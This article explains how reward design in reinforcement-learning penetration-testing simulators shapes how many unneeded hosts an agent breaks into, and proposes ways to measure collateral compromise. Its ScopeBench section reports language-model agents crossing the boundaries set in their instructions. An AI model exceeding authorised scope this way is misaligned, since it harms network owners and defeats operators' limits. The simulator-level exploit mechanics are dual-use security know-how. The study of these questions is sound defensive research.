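# Reward design in reinforcement-learning penetration-testing agents and the exploration it induces

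## Reinforcement learning and the network simulators

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of it. Researchers have used the method since at least 2018 to train programs that attack computer networks, nearly always simulated ones, in the hope of automating the security check called penetration testing. What such a program learns to do depends on what it is rewarded for. The reward can lead it to break into fewer or more machines on the way to its goal, or leave that number to chance.

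A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, made to find weaknesses before an intruder does. As *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz, 2018) describes it, testers usually start by scanning the network to learn which machines are on it and what software they run. They then use an exploit, a program or piece of data that takes advantage of a known flaw, to gain access to a machine, and repeat the process from there until they reach their target. Tools such as the scanner Nmap and the exploit library Metasploit do much of the low-level work, but a skilled person still has to choose what to attack next. Earlier attempts to automate that choice needed either a full description of the network or a table of how likely each exploit was to succeed, and both go out of date quickly. Schwartz used reinforcement learning because the program can learn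 how well exploits work by trying them. As far as he knew, nobody had applied it to penetration testing before.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is whatever it acts on. In Schwartz's simulator, the state of the environment at each moment records, for every machine, whether the agent has compromised it, whether the agent can reach it, and whether each exploitable service is present, absent or unknown. An action is a scan or an exploit aimed at one machine. The reward for an action is a single number, here the value of any machine the action compromised minus the cost of the action. An episode is one complete attack, from a fresh start until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps.

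The return adds up the rewards from a given step onwards and gives later ones less weight:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the value Schwartz used, a reward of 100 ten steps ahead counts as 100 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Training optimizes only for expected return, so breaking into one more machine matters only through the rewards and penalties that follow from it.

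A Markov decision process (MDP) combines these parts in one mathematical object. In *NASimJax*, Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues (2026) write it in the standard form ⟨S, A, P, R, ρ₀, γ⟩, where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, P(s′|s,a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, R is the reward function, ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states and γ is the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

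An MDP assumes that the agent sees the whole state, which a real intruder does not. The partially observable form (POMDP) adds a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation after each action. The agent then has to act on its history of observations or on a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Partial observability makes the problem more realistic and much harder to solve. Schwartz recounts that Sarraute and colleagues, who modelled penetration testing as a POMDP in 2012, had to break the network up into separate problems of one machine each. Schwartz used the simpler MDP and assumed that the agent knows the layout of the network from the start. Even so, the number of states grows as 3 to the power of the number of services times the number of machines. His test networks had 16 machines and five services, which gives 3⁸⁰,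 or about 10³⁸, states, too many to list.

### How NASim works

The simulator that Schwartz wrote for his thesis grew into NASim, the Network Attack Simulator, which he and his supervisor Hanna Kurniawati released in 2019. Simon and colleagues describe it as the most widely adopted simulator in the field. Its main attraction is speed, since training an agent can take millions of attempts and virtual machines are too slow for that. Schwartz's original version ran between about 17,000 and 126,000 actions a second on a laptop, whereas a pair of virtual machines ran roughly four scans a second and took several seconds for one exploit.

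A NASim network consists of individual machines, called hosts, grouped into subnets. Hosts in the same subnet can communicate freely unless a host's own firewall blocks it. A table specifies which pairs of subnets are connected, and a firewall on each connection lists the services allowed in each direction.

NASim's *Creating Custom Scenarios* describes the attacker's scans, exploits and privilege escalations. Four kinds of scan reveal a host's services, its operating system, its running processes, and the other hosts it can see across the network. An exploit requires a host that the agent has discovered and can reach, with the right service and operating system. It then succeeds with a fixed probability and gives the agent either limited user access or full control as root. A privilege escalation raises user access to root, but some exploits make it unnecessary. In the example network of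 NASim's *Understanding Scenarios*, an exploit of the FTP service has a cost of 1, succeeds with probability 0.9 and yields root at once, while an exploit of the web service has a cost of 3, never fails and yields only user access. NASim's *A simple and fast simulator for remote network pen-testing* dates privilege escalation to version 0.7.0, of September 2020. In the thesis version, one successful exploit fully compromised a machine.

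The reachability rule is the most important one for determining how many hosts an agent needs. In Schwartz's original version, a host is reachable if its subnet is open to the internet, if it shares a subnet with a compromised host, or if its subnet connects directly to one that contains a compromised host. One compromised host therefore makes every neighbouring subnet reachable, and a second host in the same subnet adds no others. But if a host's firewall accepts traffic from one neighbour and rejects it from another, it matters which neighbour the agent controls.

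In NASim's smallest standard scenario, *tiny*, the firewall determines the agent's route. The scenario has three subnets of one host each, with targets in the second and third, and only the first is open to the internet. The firewall blocks all traffic from the first subnet to the second, but allows the remote-login service SSH from the first to the third and from the third to the second. An agent therefore has to compromise all three hosts, in the order first, third, second.

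Larger networks leave more room for break-ins the task doesn't require. Each of the three fixed networks in Schwartz's experiments had 16 machines. An attacker needed to compromise at least three, so an agent could complete the task and still break into up to 13 others. NASim's *Environment* documents a function that computes this minimum for any scenario. The simulator's upper bound on the score likewise assumes the agent exploits only one host in each subnet it has to cross, plus the targets.

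A NASim episode ends when the agent has compromised every target host, which NASim calls a sensitive host, or when it reaches the step limit. An agent that breaks into hosts it does not need must therefore do so before it compromises the last target.

By default NASim is partially observable, though less strictly than the term suggests. NASim's *Sim-to-Real Gap Considerations* acknowledges that the list of available actions gives the agent the address of every host on the network, including hosts it has yet to discover. Each host's configuration and value remain hidden. According to the release notes in NASim's *Welcome to Network Attack Simulator's documentation!*, since version 0.9.0 any level of access to a host reveals its value. An agent that finds a host is worth nothing after gaining user-level access can therefore skip the actions needed to escalate to root, but it must still break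 in to find this out.

### The other simulators

Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023), in *NASimEmu*, joined a modified NASim to an emulator, in which virtual machines run real operating systems and Metasploit carries out the agent's actions. They also made each episode end only when the agent chooses a special terminal action, because a real attacker cannot know how many hosts hold sensitive data. An agent can therefore continue after it has found every target, and it may have good reason to, since, as far as it knows, the next subnet could hold another. NASimEmu does not model stolen passwords or other credentials, and it has no active defender. Its firewalls either allow all traffic between two subnets or block all of it. It also assumes that an exploit will work wherever the matching service is running, which is often untrue of real machines.

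NASimJax, by Simon and colleagues, is a rewrite of NASim for graphics processors. It reaches four million steps a second, up to 80 times NASim's rate, and generates a new random network for each episode so that an agent cannot memorise one route. Its developers chose to omit detection and response by a defender, the timing of exploits, how an intruder keeps its access, and data theft. On larger networks of 40 hosts, the two baseline learning algorithms solved only about 37 and 15 per cent of episodes, and Simon and colleagues did not regard either result as a meaningful policy.

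CyberBattleSim, which a Microsoft research team released in 2021, models lateral movement, in which an attacker moves from one machine to another inside a network. Unlike NASimEmu, it includes credentials that the attacker can find and use. Janisch and colleagues report that CyberBattleSim's developers consider it too simplistic for real-world use. A later extension, C-CyberBattleSim, builds its scenarios from real vulnerability databases and real scanner output.

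CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, puts an attacker and a defender, called the red agent and the blue agent, on the same network. It is best known for the CAGE challenges, a series of four public competitions in automated defence. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) describes the second challenge, which has been much studied. Its network has a user subnet, an enterprise subnet and an operational subnet, and the red agent starts with a permanent foothold on one user machine. The challenge's red agents follow scripts and do not learn. Emerson and colleagues also found bugs that affect any count of compromised hosts. The blue agent's reward is supposed to depend on how many hosts the red agent has exploited, but only certain kinds of exploit reliably triggered that reward. MiniCAGE, their faster version of the environment, can train both red and blue agents. According to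 Janisch and colleagues, the emulator that CybORG's developers announced never appeared.

### A running example

A network of five hosts is enough to show what the different parts of a reward do.

| Host | Position | Within reach once the agent has |
|---|---|---|
| D | entry subnet | nothing: it is open to the internet |
| A1, A2, A3 | middle subnet | root on D |
| T | target subnet | root on any one of A1, A2 and A3 |

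To gain root on any host, the agent needs one exploit and one privilege escalation. Each attempt costs 3 and succeeds with probability 0.9, and the agent can retry after a failure. Root on T is worth 100 and ends the episode. In the basic version, the agent sees the whole network and doesn't need to scan; in versions where it does, each scan costs 1. The costs of 1 and 3 come from NASimJax, whose developers chose the ratio to discourage agents from trying exploits without gathering information. The other figures were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Requiring root before the agent can move on is stricter than Schwartz's original rule, which let it move on from any compromised host.

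Each action succeeds with probability 0.9, so it takes 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 attempts on average and reduces the total reward by 3.33. Gaining root on one host reduces it by 6.67. The shortest route runs through D, any one of the A hosts, and T, and reduces the reward by 20 on average, leaving 80 of the 100 before discounting. The agent completes this route without a failure in about 53 per cent of episodes (0.9⁶). Once it has root on A1, breaking into the other two hosts in the middle subnet doesn't let it reach any new hosts, and each would reduce the reward by another 6.67. An agent that breaks into them anyway has either received some other reward for doing so or learned the task imperfectly.

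### Two meanings of exploration

In reinforcement learning, exploration normally means trial and error during training. An agent that always took the action it currently rated best might never discover a better one. The most common remedy is epsilon-greedy choice, in which the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. Schwartz started ε at 1, so his agents acted at random at first, and let it decay towards 0.05.

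Exploration can also refer to how far an agent goes through a network after training. This is measured by its spread, the number of hosts it compromises in one episode. The owner of a real network has reason to care about spread, but very little reason to care what the agent broke into while training in a simulator.

The two are connected, because an agent can only learn the value of what it has tried. Schwartz's agents used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the return to be had from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step the algorithm moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards what the agent has just experienced:

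Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Suppose that an agent in the running example first reaches T through D, A1 and A2, and repeats that route until its estimates settle. Once it has root on D and A1, it values attacking A2 at about 87, ignoring discounting. Attacking T directly is worth about 93, but the agent has never tried that from this position, so its estimate is still at the initial value of 0. Then a random choice makes it attack T directly, and the exploit succeeds. The agent receives a reward of −3 for the action and enters a state it has never visited, whose estimates are all 0. With α = 0.1, as in Schwartz's settings, the new estimate for attacking T is 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3. The estimate for the better action has therefore fallen slightly, and the agent goes back to attacking A2 in the next episode.

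Only many more random tries will correct this error. Q-learning converges on the right values, but the proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. If ε decays too soon, the detour through A2 becomes part of the trained policy, although the agent was never rewarded for it. This example is a calculation from a deliberately unlucky start, and it applies to tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate for every state. A neural network shares what it learns between similar states and may well correct the error sooner.

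Random choice can also carry over directly into testing if the researchers leave it switched on. At ε = 0.05, a seven-action attack has about a 30 per cent chance of containing at least one random choice, though most such choices would be harmless. Simon and colleagues tested one of their algorithms both ways, and it did better when it always took its best-rated action.

Studies seldom report spread. Simon and colleagues measured the share of networks their agents solved, and they note that this does not capture the quality of the attack path. Fragkos and Jones compared trained attackers in NASim with brute-force and random ones by counting actions, and the trained agents finished in fewer than 28. Action counts do not determine spread, because 27 actions are enough to gain root on a dozen hosts at two actions per host, or on only three after a lot of scanning.

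## How to count hosts compromised without need

An agent that compromises five hosts may have needed all five, or only three. To tell which, a researcher has to sort the hosts by what each one did for the attack. The count depends on how the researcher treats hosts that looked promising but proved useless.

### Classes of host

A target host is one the agent is meant to compromise, and NASim's scenario files list the targets by address. A stepping-stone host is not a target but lies on the route the agent takes to one. In the running example, an agent that reaches the target T through D and A1 uses both as stepping stones. In NASim's *tiny* scenario, the agent has to pass through one target to reach the other, and it makes sense to count such a host once, as a target.

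Calling all the remaining hosts irrelevant would be ambiguous, because a host can turn out to be useless without having been a mistake to compromise. Suppose that only one of A1, A2 and A3 can reach T, that each is equally likely to be the one, and that the agent can find out only by gaining root. An agent that tries A1, then A2, then A3, and reaches T from A3, has compromised two useless hosts, but neither was a mistake. The right host is equally likely to come first, second or third, so every strategy compromises at least one useless host per attack on average. A1 and A2 are searched hosts, meaning that the agent compromised them to find out whether they held or led to the target, and they did not.

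In the basic version of the example, the agent can see from the start that any of the three hosts leads to T. If it still gains root on all three, two of them are surplus because they neither gave a route nor helped the search. Both agents end up with the same five hosts and differ only in what they knew at the time.

Searching often requires break-ins because some information is available only from inside a host. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) introduces StochNASim, a version of NASim that generates a new network for each episode. In StochNASim, an agent needs user access to a host to scan its processes, and root access to scan the subnet around it. To separate searched hosts from surplus ones, a researcher therefore needs a record of what the agent had observed before each break-in, as well as the final list of compromised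 hosts. Without that record, the researcher can count only the total of the two classes, the collateral compromise.

Whether a host is out of scope depends only on what the client has authorised, so stepping stones and surplus hosts can each be in or out of scope. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) gives an example from a university network. The agent's prompt listed the address ranges it was allowed to test, covering thousands of addresses, and forbade it to access or test anything outside them. Inside the ranges, the agent was to find and exploit every vulnerability it could, so no host there could be surplus, and only the scope limited how far the agent should spread.

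### Five measures

Let C be the set of hosts the agent compromises in an episode, and m the size of the smallest set that would be enough to reach every target. Let n be the size of the smallest part of C that would still have been enough. X is the set of out-of-scope hosts, w_h is the harm done by compromising host h, and V is the set of hosts the agent scans individually. Then:

excess = |C| − m

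needed share = n / |C|

out-of-scope count = |C ∩ X|

weighted harm = Σ w_h, summed over the hosts in C ∩ X

scanned only = |V \ C|, the number of hosts in V that are not in C

In the running example, suppose A2 and A3 are out of scope. A2 is a spare test machine with a harm weight of 1, and A3 is a payroll server with a harm weight of 10. The smallest sufficient set has three hosts.

| Compromised | Scanned | Excess | Needed share | Out-of-scope count | Weighted harm | Scanned only |
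|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, A1, T | D, A1, T | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D, A3, T | D, A3, T | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| D, A1, T | all five | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| all five | all five | 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 11 | 0 |

The agent in the second row has perfect scores for excess and needed share, although it broke into the payroll server without permission. The exhaustive agent in the last row has a scanned-only count of 0 because it compromised every host it scanned. The scanned-only count is meaningful only alongside the number of compromised hosts, because a high value could indicate restraint or just a lot of scanning.

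A long route raises an agent's excess but does not lower its needed share. Suppose the network had a second way to T, through two more hosts, B1 and B2. An agent that compromises D, B1, B2 and T has an excess of 1 but a needed share of 1.0, because that route requires all four. The needed share also does not show how many unneeded hosts an agent compromised. An agent that needed 30 hosts and compromised 50 scores 0.6, the same as the exhaustive agent here, with 20 unneeded hosts instead of two.

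The value of m can be wrong. According to NASim's documentation, the simulator's upper bound on the score assumes that every target can be exploited from any connected subnet, which may not be true. If a firewall forces the agent to take a longer route, an excess calculated on that assumption will include hosts the agent could not have avoided.

### What the counts leave out

The running example has three smallest sets, one for each of A1, A2 and A3. A researcher who treated D, A1, T as the correct path and counted departures from it would penalise an agent for using A2, which is just as good. Excess avoids this error, but it is calculated separately for each episode. An agent that picks a different middle host each time has an excess of 0 in every episode, yet over a series of weekly tests it would break into the whole network.

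C doesn't include failed attacks. An agent that launches one exploit at A2, fails and moves on gets the same excess as an agent that never touched A2, although a failed exploit can still crash a service. The excess also depends on the threshold for compromise. Becker, Reti and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing*, count a machine as compromised only when the attacker gains root. By that definition, an agent could gain user access to both A2 and A3, never gain root on either, and still have an excess of 0.

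Averages can hide rare episodes in which the agent spreads very widely. In Schwartz's 16-machine networks, where an attacker needs at least three machines, one agent might take a single extra machine in every episode, while another takes none in twelve episodes out of thirteen and all 13 in the remaining one. Both have a mean excess of 1, but the second agent takes over the entire network in about 8 per cent of episodes. Reporting the maximum, or the share of episodes above some limit, would reveal the difference. An average over successful episodes alone also omits any episode in which the agent sweeps through the network and never finds the target.

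### What published studies report

Most studies report some combination of return, the share of episodes solved and the number of steps to the goal. All three can be identical for agents with very different spread. Take two policies in the running example:

- The wide policy gains root on D, A1, A2, A3 and T, in that order.
- The narrow policy gains root on D and A1, repeats the whole attack on A1 twice more to no effect, and then takes T.

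This example assumes that a repeated action has the same penalty and failure rate as the first attempt. Each policy needs ten successful actions. On average, these take 11.1 attempts and incur a total penalty of 33.3. Both policies always reach T, and both have an expected return of 66.7 before discounting. Their expected returns are also equal with discounting, because the penalties and the final reward arrive at the same times. But the wide policy compromises five hosts and the narrow one three.

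Simon, Libin and Mees found a milder version of this in practice. Three of their trained agents finished in 15 to 20 steps on average, with total rewards between 140 and 180. But one agent scanned hosts and chose exploits to match, while another did no scanning and tried every exploit in turn. They warn against judging policies by learning curves and final rewards alone. They compared the kinds of action each agent took but did not report how many hosts it broke into beyond the targets.

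Schwartz reported the share of episodes solved and the mean and maximum reward. Becker and colleagues criticise earlier studies for inadequate metrics, and report reward, the number of network variants solved and the number of actions. The goal in their study is to compromise as many machines as possible, so no compromise counts as unnecessary.

Hassan, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *DYNAS*, extended NASimEmu with intrusion detection and larger networks. They report the usual figures (reward per step, return, episode length and the number of sensitive hosts captured). In one scenario without active defences, 39 of the 83 hosts were targets, and their agent captured 36.1 of these on average. These figures don't show how many of the other 44 hosts it broke into. The "captured hosts" in the abstract are also only targets, so the agent's gains of 26 and 30 per cent over the next-best method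 in two scenarios are not evidence that it spread more widely.

Studies that do measure spread often treat it as success. *Projecting Latent RL Actions* (2026) scores its attack task by the percentage of nodes the agent compromises. *xOffense* (2025), which tests language-model agents, divides the number of machines compromised by the total, with every machine a target. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021) separates the goal of owning a given percentage of the network from that of reaching its most valuable asset. An attacker with the second goal could be judged by how little of the network it owned on the way, but the study treats ownership only as a goal.

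Other studies address the question only indirectly. *Crown Jewels Analysis using Reinforcement Learning with Attack Graphs* (2021) counts the hops to each target, which measures the length of the route but leaves out break-ins off it. *CyGym* (2025) lists the average number of devices compromised over a period as something a simulator should be able to report, but does not separate needed devices from the rest. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes the second CAGE challenge, whose organisers scored each defender by total reward, with 0 as the best possible. A lower total can reflect the attacker's footholds or the defender's decisions to restore machines, so it cannot be converted into a number of hosts.

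Evaluations of language-model attackers follow much the same pattern. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) covers 19 benchmarks, most of which use some form of success rate as the main measure. *ZERO-APT* (2026) uses 13 measures, including attack length, repeated attempts and the variety of actions.

A search of the literature up to October 2026 found no study that counts the hosts a trained attacker compromised without need. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) comes closest in its stated aim, since its attacker must complete a set of goal steps while avoiding unneeded steps. But those goal steps consist of reading and changing data on every host in the network, so no host is compromised without need.

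For out-of-scope actions, the nearest equivalent is a benchmark for language-model agents. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeBench*, give each run a single label:

Y = max y(a_k), taken over all the agent's actions a_k

Here y(a_k) is 1 if action a_k crosses the boundary stated in the agent's instructions and 0 otherwise. An attempt counts even if the target returns an error, so the label includes failed attempts that a count of successful break-ins would miss. But the label is the same for one violation as for fifty. If the agents in the table had been told to avoid A2 and A3, the one that went through A3 alone and the one that took all five hosts would both score 1. Many of the boundaries also concern actions on a permitted host, such as reassigning a support ticket, so even counting every violation would not give the number of hosts compromised.

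The benchmark also shows that a measure based on success can miss many violations. Caldwell and colleagues designed every task so that an agent can reach the goal only by crossing the boundary, so any success proves a violation. In the 1,440 runs with a stated scope, a second language model acting as judge found 331 further violations by agents that had not submitted the answer. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the only errors a human audit found in the judge's decisions were false alarms.

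### The Sandia comparison

*Hacking Distributed Energy Resource Power Plant Infrastructure using Reinforcement Learning*, by Fragkos and Jones of Sandia National Laboratories, reports numbers that look like evidence about spread but are not. They used NASim to model a solar power plant with five hosts: a gateway, a controller and three Windows machines, which were the targets. They trained one agent with a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network, and another with Deep SARSA, a similar method that learns from the next action the agent actually takes. They compared these agents with a brute-force attacker, which works through all possible actions, and an attacker that acts at random.

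| Task | Actions by trained agents | Actions by brute force | Actions at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the first subnet | 2 | 52 | 12 |
| Scan services and processes on the targets | 22 to 28 | over 200 | over 200 |
| Gain root on the targets | within 25 | about 188 | over 400 |

On the last task, the trained agents were clearly more efficient, with a total reward of more than 600, against about 425 for brute force and 105 for random choice. The firewall allows traffic from the internet only to the gateway, from the gateway only to the controller, and from the controller to the targets. Any attacker that finishes must therefore compromise all five hosts, so its excess is 0 however many actions it wastes.

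Fragkos and Jones describe some of the trained agents' exploits as unnecessary. On the second task, which was only to scan, the DQN agent launched 9 exploits when it could see the whole network and 11 when it could not. The SARSA agent launched 6 and 10. But if their version of NASim kept the rule that a process scan requires user access, the agents had to break into all five hosts to finish the scans. With the success probabilities Fragkos and Jones set, 0.9 for the gateway and controller and 0.8 for each of the three targets, this takes 2/0.9 + 3/0.8, or about 6 exploits on average. The SARSA agent's 6 would then be about as few as could be expected, and bad luck may account for some of the extra 3 to 5 in the other runs.

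## Rewards for the target and rewards for every host

In NASim, a host that leads nowhere new is worth breaking into only if the agent collects more for it than the break-in costs. The author of the scenario sets both amounts. Schwartz defined the reward for one step as

R(s′, a, s) = value(s′, s) − cost(a)

Here value(s′, s) is the value of any machine newly compromised when action a moves the network from state s to s′, or 0 if there is none. The agent receives this value only once per host, whereas the CAGE challenges score every turn. In current versions, the agent receives a target's value when it gains root. In the running example, a successful exploit therefore gives a reward of −3, and the following privilege escalation gives the host's value minus 3.

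A target-only reward scheme rewards the agent only for compromising target hosts, while a per-host scheme rewards it for every host it compromises. NASim's formula covers both, since they differ only in whether ordinary hosts have a value of 0. Schwartz wrote that the formula gives the attacker the goal of compromising every machine with a positive value at the least cost, which is almost right, except that for some of these machines the cost of compromising them exceeds their value.

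### When an extra host pays

Suppose an action costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the agent repeats it until it works. The agent always pays for the first attempt, pays for a second with probability 1 − p, and so on. The expected total is

c + (1 − p)c + (1 − p)²c + … = c/p

The total for a host is the sum of these totals over all the actions needed to gain root on it. In the running example, this is 6/0.9, or about 6.67.

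A host can also be worth taking for what lies behind it. Let v be the host's value, k its price and W the best expected return still available from the rest of the network. Without discounting, taking the host raises the agent's expected return when

v + (W with the host − W without it) > k

Under a target-only reward, the entry host D has a value of 0, but it is well worth taking because the agent can earn another 86.7 with it and nothing without it. Once the agent holds A1, taking A2 opens no new route, so the two values of W are equal and the condition reduces to v > k. A2 is therefore worth taking if its value exceeds 6.67.

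The next table gives D and the three A hosts the same value and leaves T at 100.

| Value of each ordinary host | Return from D, A1, T | Return from all five hosts | Gain from each extra host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 66.7 | −6.67 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 86.7 | −1.67 |
| 6.67 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 106.7 | +3.33 |

At a value of 5, the best policy leaves A2 and A3 alone, and at 10 it takes both. At 6.67, taking them and leaving them give the same return, so how far the agent spreads depends on random variation in training.

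A value below the threshold can still affect what an agent learns, because it reduces how much return a needless break-in loses. With ordinary hosts worth 0, taking A2 by mistake reduces the return from 80 to 73.3, a loss of about 8 per cent. With ordinary hosts worth 5, the return falls from 90 to 88.3, a loss of less than 2 per cent. The learning algorithm then has to detect a difference of 1.67, while luck with the exploits alone gives the return from the three-host route a standard deviation of about 2.6 between episodes. Such mistakes would probably last longer in training, though this is an inference from the arithmetic.

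The threshold also falls once a break-in is under way. An agent that already has user access to A2, perhaps from a random action or in order to scan the host's processes, needs only the privilege escalation, which has an expected cost of 3.33. If A2 is worth 5, the agent should now escalate, even though it should not have started the break-in.

In StochNASim, Simon and colleagues' variant of NASim, each host runs one of two operating systems, one of two services and one of two processes. Each exploit works on one combination of system and service, and each escalation works on one combination of system and process. An agent that doesn't know a host's configuration and scans for all three facts loses another 3 points of reward, which brings the total deduction to 9.67 per host. A host worth 10 then yields a net reward of only 0.33.

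If every combination is equally likely, an agent that tries the four exploits and then the four escalations in turn will make an average of 1.5 wrong attempts of each kind. These add at least 9 to its action penalties, bringing the total to about 15.7. A host with a reward of 10 would therefore be worth attacking for an agent that scans but not for one that guesses. One of the agents Simon and colleagues trained did learn to guess in this way.

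### The values in use

Studies differ widely in how much they reward an agent for taking a host and how much they penalize the actions used to take it. The penalties in this table exclude those for scans and wrong guesses.

| Setting | Value of an ordinary host | Value of a target | Price of one host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's thesis | 0 | 10 | 1.25 to 5 |
| NASim's *tiny* scenario | 0 | 100 | 2.25 |
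| StochNASim | 5 | 100 | 6.67 |
| Becker and colleagues | 100 | no separate targets | about 3 |

The thesis figure is a range because exploits cost 1 and, by default, succeed with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. In *tiny*, an exploit costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.8, and the escalation costs 1 and always works, so the expected total cost is 1/0.8 + 1 = 2.25.

In a handwritten NASim scenario file, an ordinary host has a value of 0 unless the file specifies another, so the reward is target-only by default. NASim also accepts negative values, which can mark a decoy. Generated networks can depart from the default of 0. For example, StochNASim uses NASim's network generator and gives every ordinary host a value of 5.

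Simon and colleagues describe this 5 as a modest reward for gaining access, part of a hierarchy meant to reflect how real attackers rank their targets. With their action costs, it reduces the net cost of breaking into each stepping-stone host from 6.67 to 1.67, but the agent still loses 1.67 on every surplus host. With the action costs in *tiny*, the same 5 would give the agent a net gain of 2.75 on every surplus host. The effect of a host value therefore depends on the action costs and success rates.

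The formula implies that StochNASim's best policy leaves surplus hosts alone, if we ignore the simulator's separate discovery bonus. Simon and colleagues did not count surplus hosts, though their networks of five to eight hosts could have included a few.

### Schwartz's experiments

The thesis is unusual because its rewards limit spread. Schwartz trained three algorithms on each of three fixed networks of 16 machines. Two machines were targets worth 10 each, and every scan or exploit subtracted 1 from the reward. Two of the algorithms were tabular Q-learning, one with epsilon-greedy selection and the other with upper confidence bound (UCB) selection, which favours actions the agent has seldom tried. The third was deep Q-learning. Each algorithm trained for two minutes per network. In that time the tabular agents completed about 172,000 to 266,000 episodes, and the deep agent about 4,000 to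 4,600.

Schwartz then ran each trained agent 30 times, with a limit of 500 steps and a 5 per cent chance of a random action at each step. Each cell below gives the share of runs solved, followed by the best reward in any run.

| Network | Random choice | Q-learning, epsilon-greedy | Q-learning, UCB | Deep Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-site | 53%, −177 | 100%, 15 | 97%, 15 | 100%, 16 |
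| Single-site | 97%, −49 | 90%, 16 | 97%, 17 | 100%, 17 |
| Standard | 40%, −98 | 100%, 16 | 97%, 16 | 100%, 16 |

A solved run earns 20 for the two targets and loses 1 per action, so the number of actions is 20 minus the reward. The trained agents' best runs earned between 15 and 17, which means they took three to five actions. Each compromised machine needs at least one exploit, and by Schwartz's count an attacker has to compromise at least three machines. A run that earned 17 therefore can't have compromised any extra machines, while one that earned 16 compromised at most one extra and one that earned 15 at most two. The spare actions in those runs could also have been scans or failed exploits.

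The limit may be tighter still for the standard network. Schwartz describes it as a tree with one entry machine, one machine in a sensitive subnet, and the rest in user subnets of at most five machines. One target is in the sensitive subnet and the other is at the end of a branch. With 14 user machines there are three user subnets, and the attacker has to pass through the first to reach the others. By that description the minimum is four machines: the entry machine, the two targets and one machine in the first user subnet. The highest possible reward would then be 16, which all three algorithms reached with no extra machines.

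These limits apply only to the best of 30 runs. Deep Q-learning solved every run, and the standard error of its reward was between 0.24 and 0.30. This is a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.6 actions, so its other runs probably had only a few spare actions too. The failed runs of the tabular agents are harder to interpret. Schwartz thought a random action had probably put the agent into an unfamiliar state, where it got stuck. An agent stuck on one useless action compromises no more machines, but its reward would be just as low if it had broken into a dozen other machines before getting stuck.

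The limit quickly stops being restrictive as runs get longer. The random attacker's best runs, for example, took 69, 118 and 197 actions on the three networks, more than enough to have compromised all 16 machines.

Schwartz also trained agents on generated networks of 3 to 43 machines. Epsilon-greedy Q-learning performed well up to 33 machines but did worse than random choice at 43. The other two algorithms declined rapidly beyond 18. As these networks grow, the number of machines an attacker can skip rises much faster than the number it must compromise. If the generator fills its user subnets, an attacker needs to compromise only five or six machines in a network of 43, so at least 37 are unnecessary. Schwartz reported solve rates and mean rewards for these larger networks, so it is unknown how many unnecessary machines his agents compromised.

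### When the episode ends

The value of a host determines whether the agent should take it, and the stopping rule affects when. Suppose each ordinary host in the running example is worth 10. If root on T ends the episode, the agent has to take A2 and A3 before T to collect their rewards. If the episode continues after T, the agent can go through D and A1 to T and take A2 and A3 afterwards. Both orders compromise all five hosts and have an expected return of 106.7. Discounting favours taking T first when the stopping rule allows it.

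The order would matter to an operator who stops the attack as soon as the agent compromises the target. By then, an agent trained with the first rule would already have root on A2 and A3, while one trained with the second would probably not have touched either.

Under a target-only reward, an agent that keeps running after T can get no more positive reward. Every further action is penalized, so the best it can do is choose the one with the smallest penalty, such as repeating a scan. NASimEmu's terminal action avoids these wasted steps.

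If an episode can't end until the agent compromises a certain host, that host is in effect a target, whatever its value. Suppose A2 and A3 are worth 1 each, and the episode ends only when the agent has compromised every host with a positive value. Compromising both lowers the agent's return by 11.3 on average. Leaving them loses at least 1 per step until the step limit, which is 1,000 in *tiny*. The agent should therefore compromise both, although the actions needed for each subtract more than six times the host's value.

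This makes the exact wording of the rule important. *Network Attack Simulator* (Schwartz, 2020) describes the goal of *tiny* as compromising every host with a non-zero value. According to NASim's documentation, the episode ends when the agent has compromised the last sensitive host. The two rules agree in *tiny* because only the targets have non-zero values. If an ordinary host had a value of 1, the agent would have to compromise it under the first rule but not under the second.

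### Rewards for taking the whole network

Becker and colleagues gave their agents a reward of 100 for every machine they fully compromised and 50 for the entry machine. The agents lost 3 for each exploit and 1 for each scan. Each exploit either always worked on a given machine or never did, so the reward for a vulnerable machine was about 30 times the penalty for the exploit needed to take it. An episode ended when the agent had compromised every vulnerable machine, or after 100 steps.

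Because of that rule, the agent solves an episode only by taking everything it can, so the number of solved episodes also measures spread. Each of the three scenarios had 24 versions that differed in the order of the hosts. In scenario A, the attacker exploits known software flaws and can take three machines besides the entry machine. In scenario B, it intercepts an unencrypted password and can take one. In scenario C, it cracks a password stored on one machine to get into another, and can take both.

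Becker and colleagues compared Q-learning with A3C, an algorithm that trains several copies of an agent in parallel, and with Penbox, an automated tool that follows a fixed decision tree.

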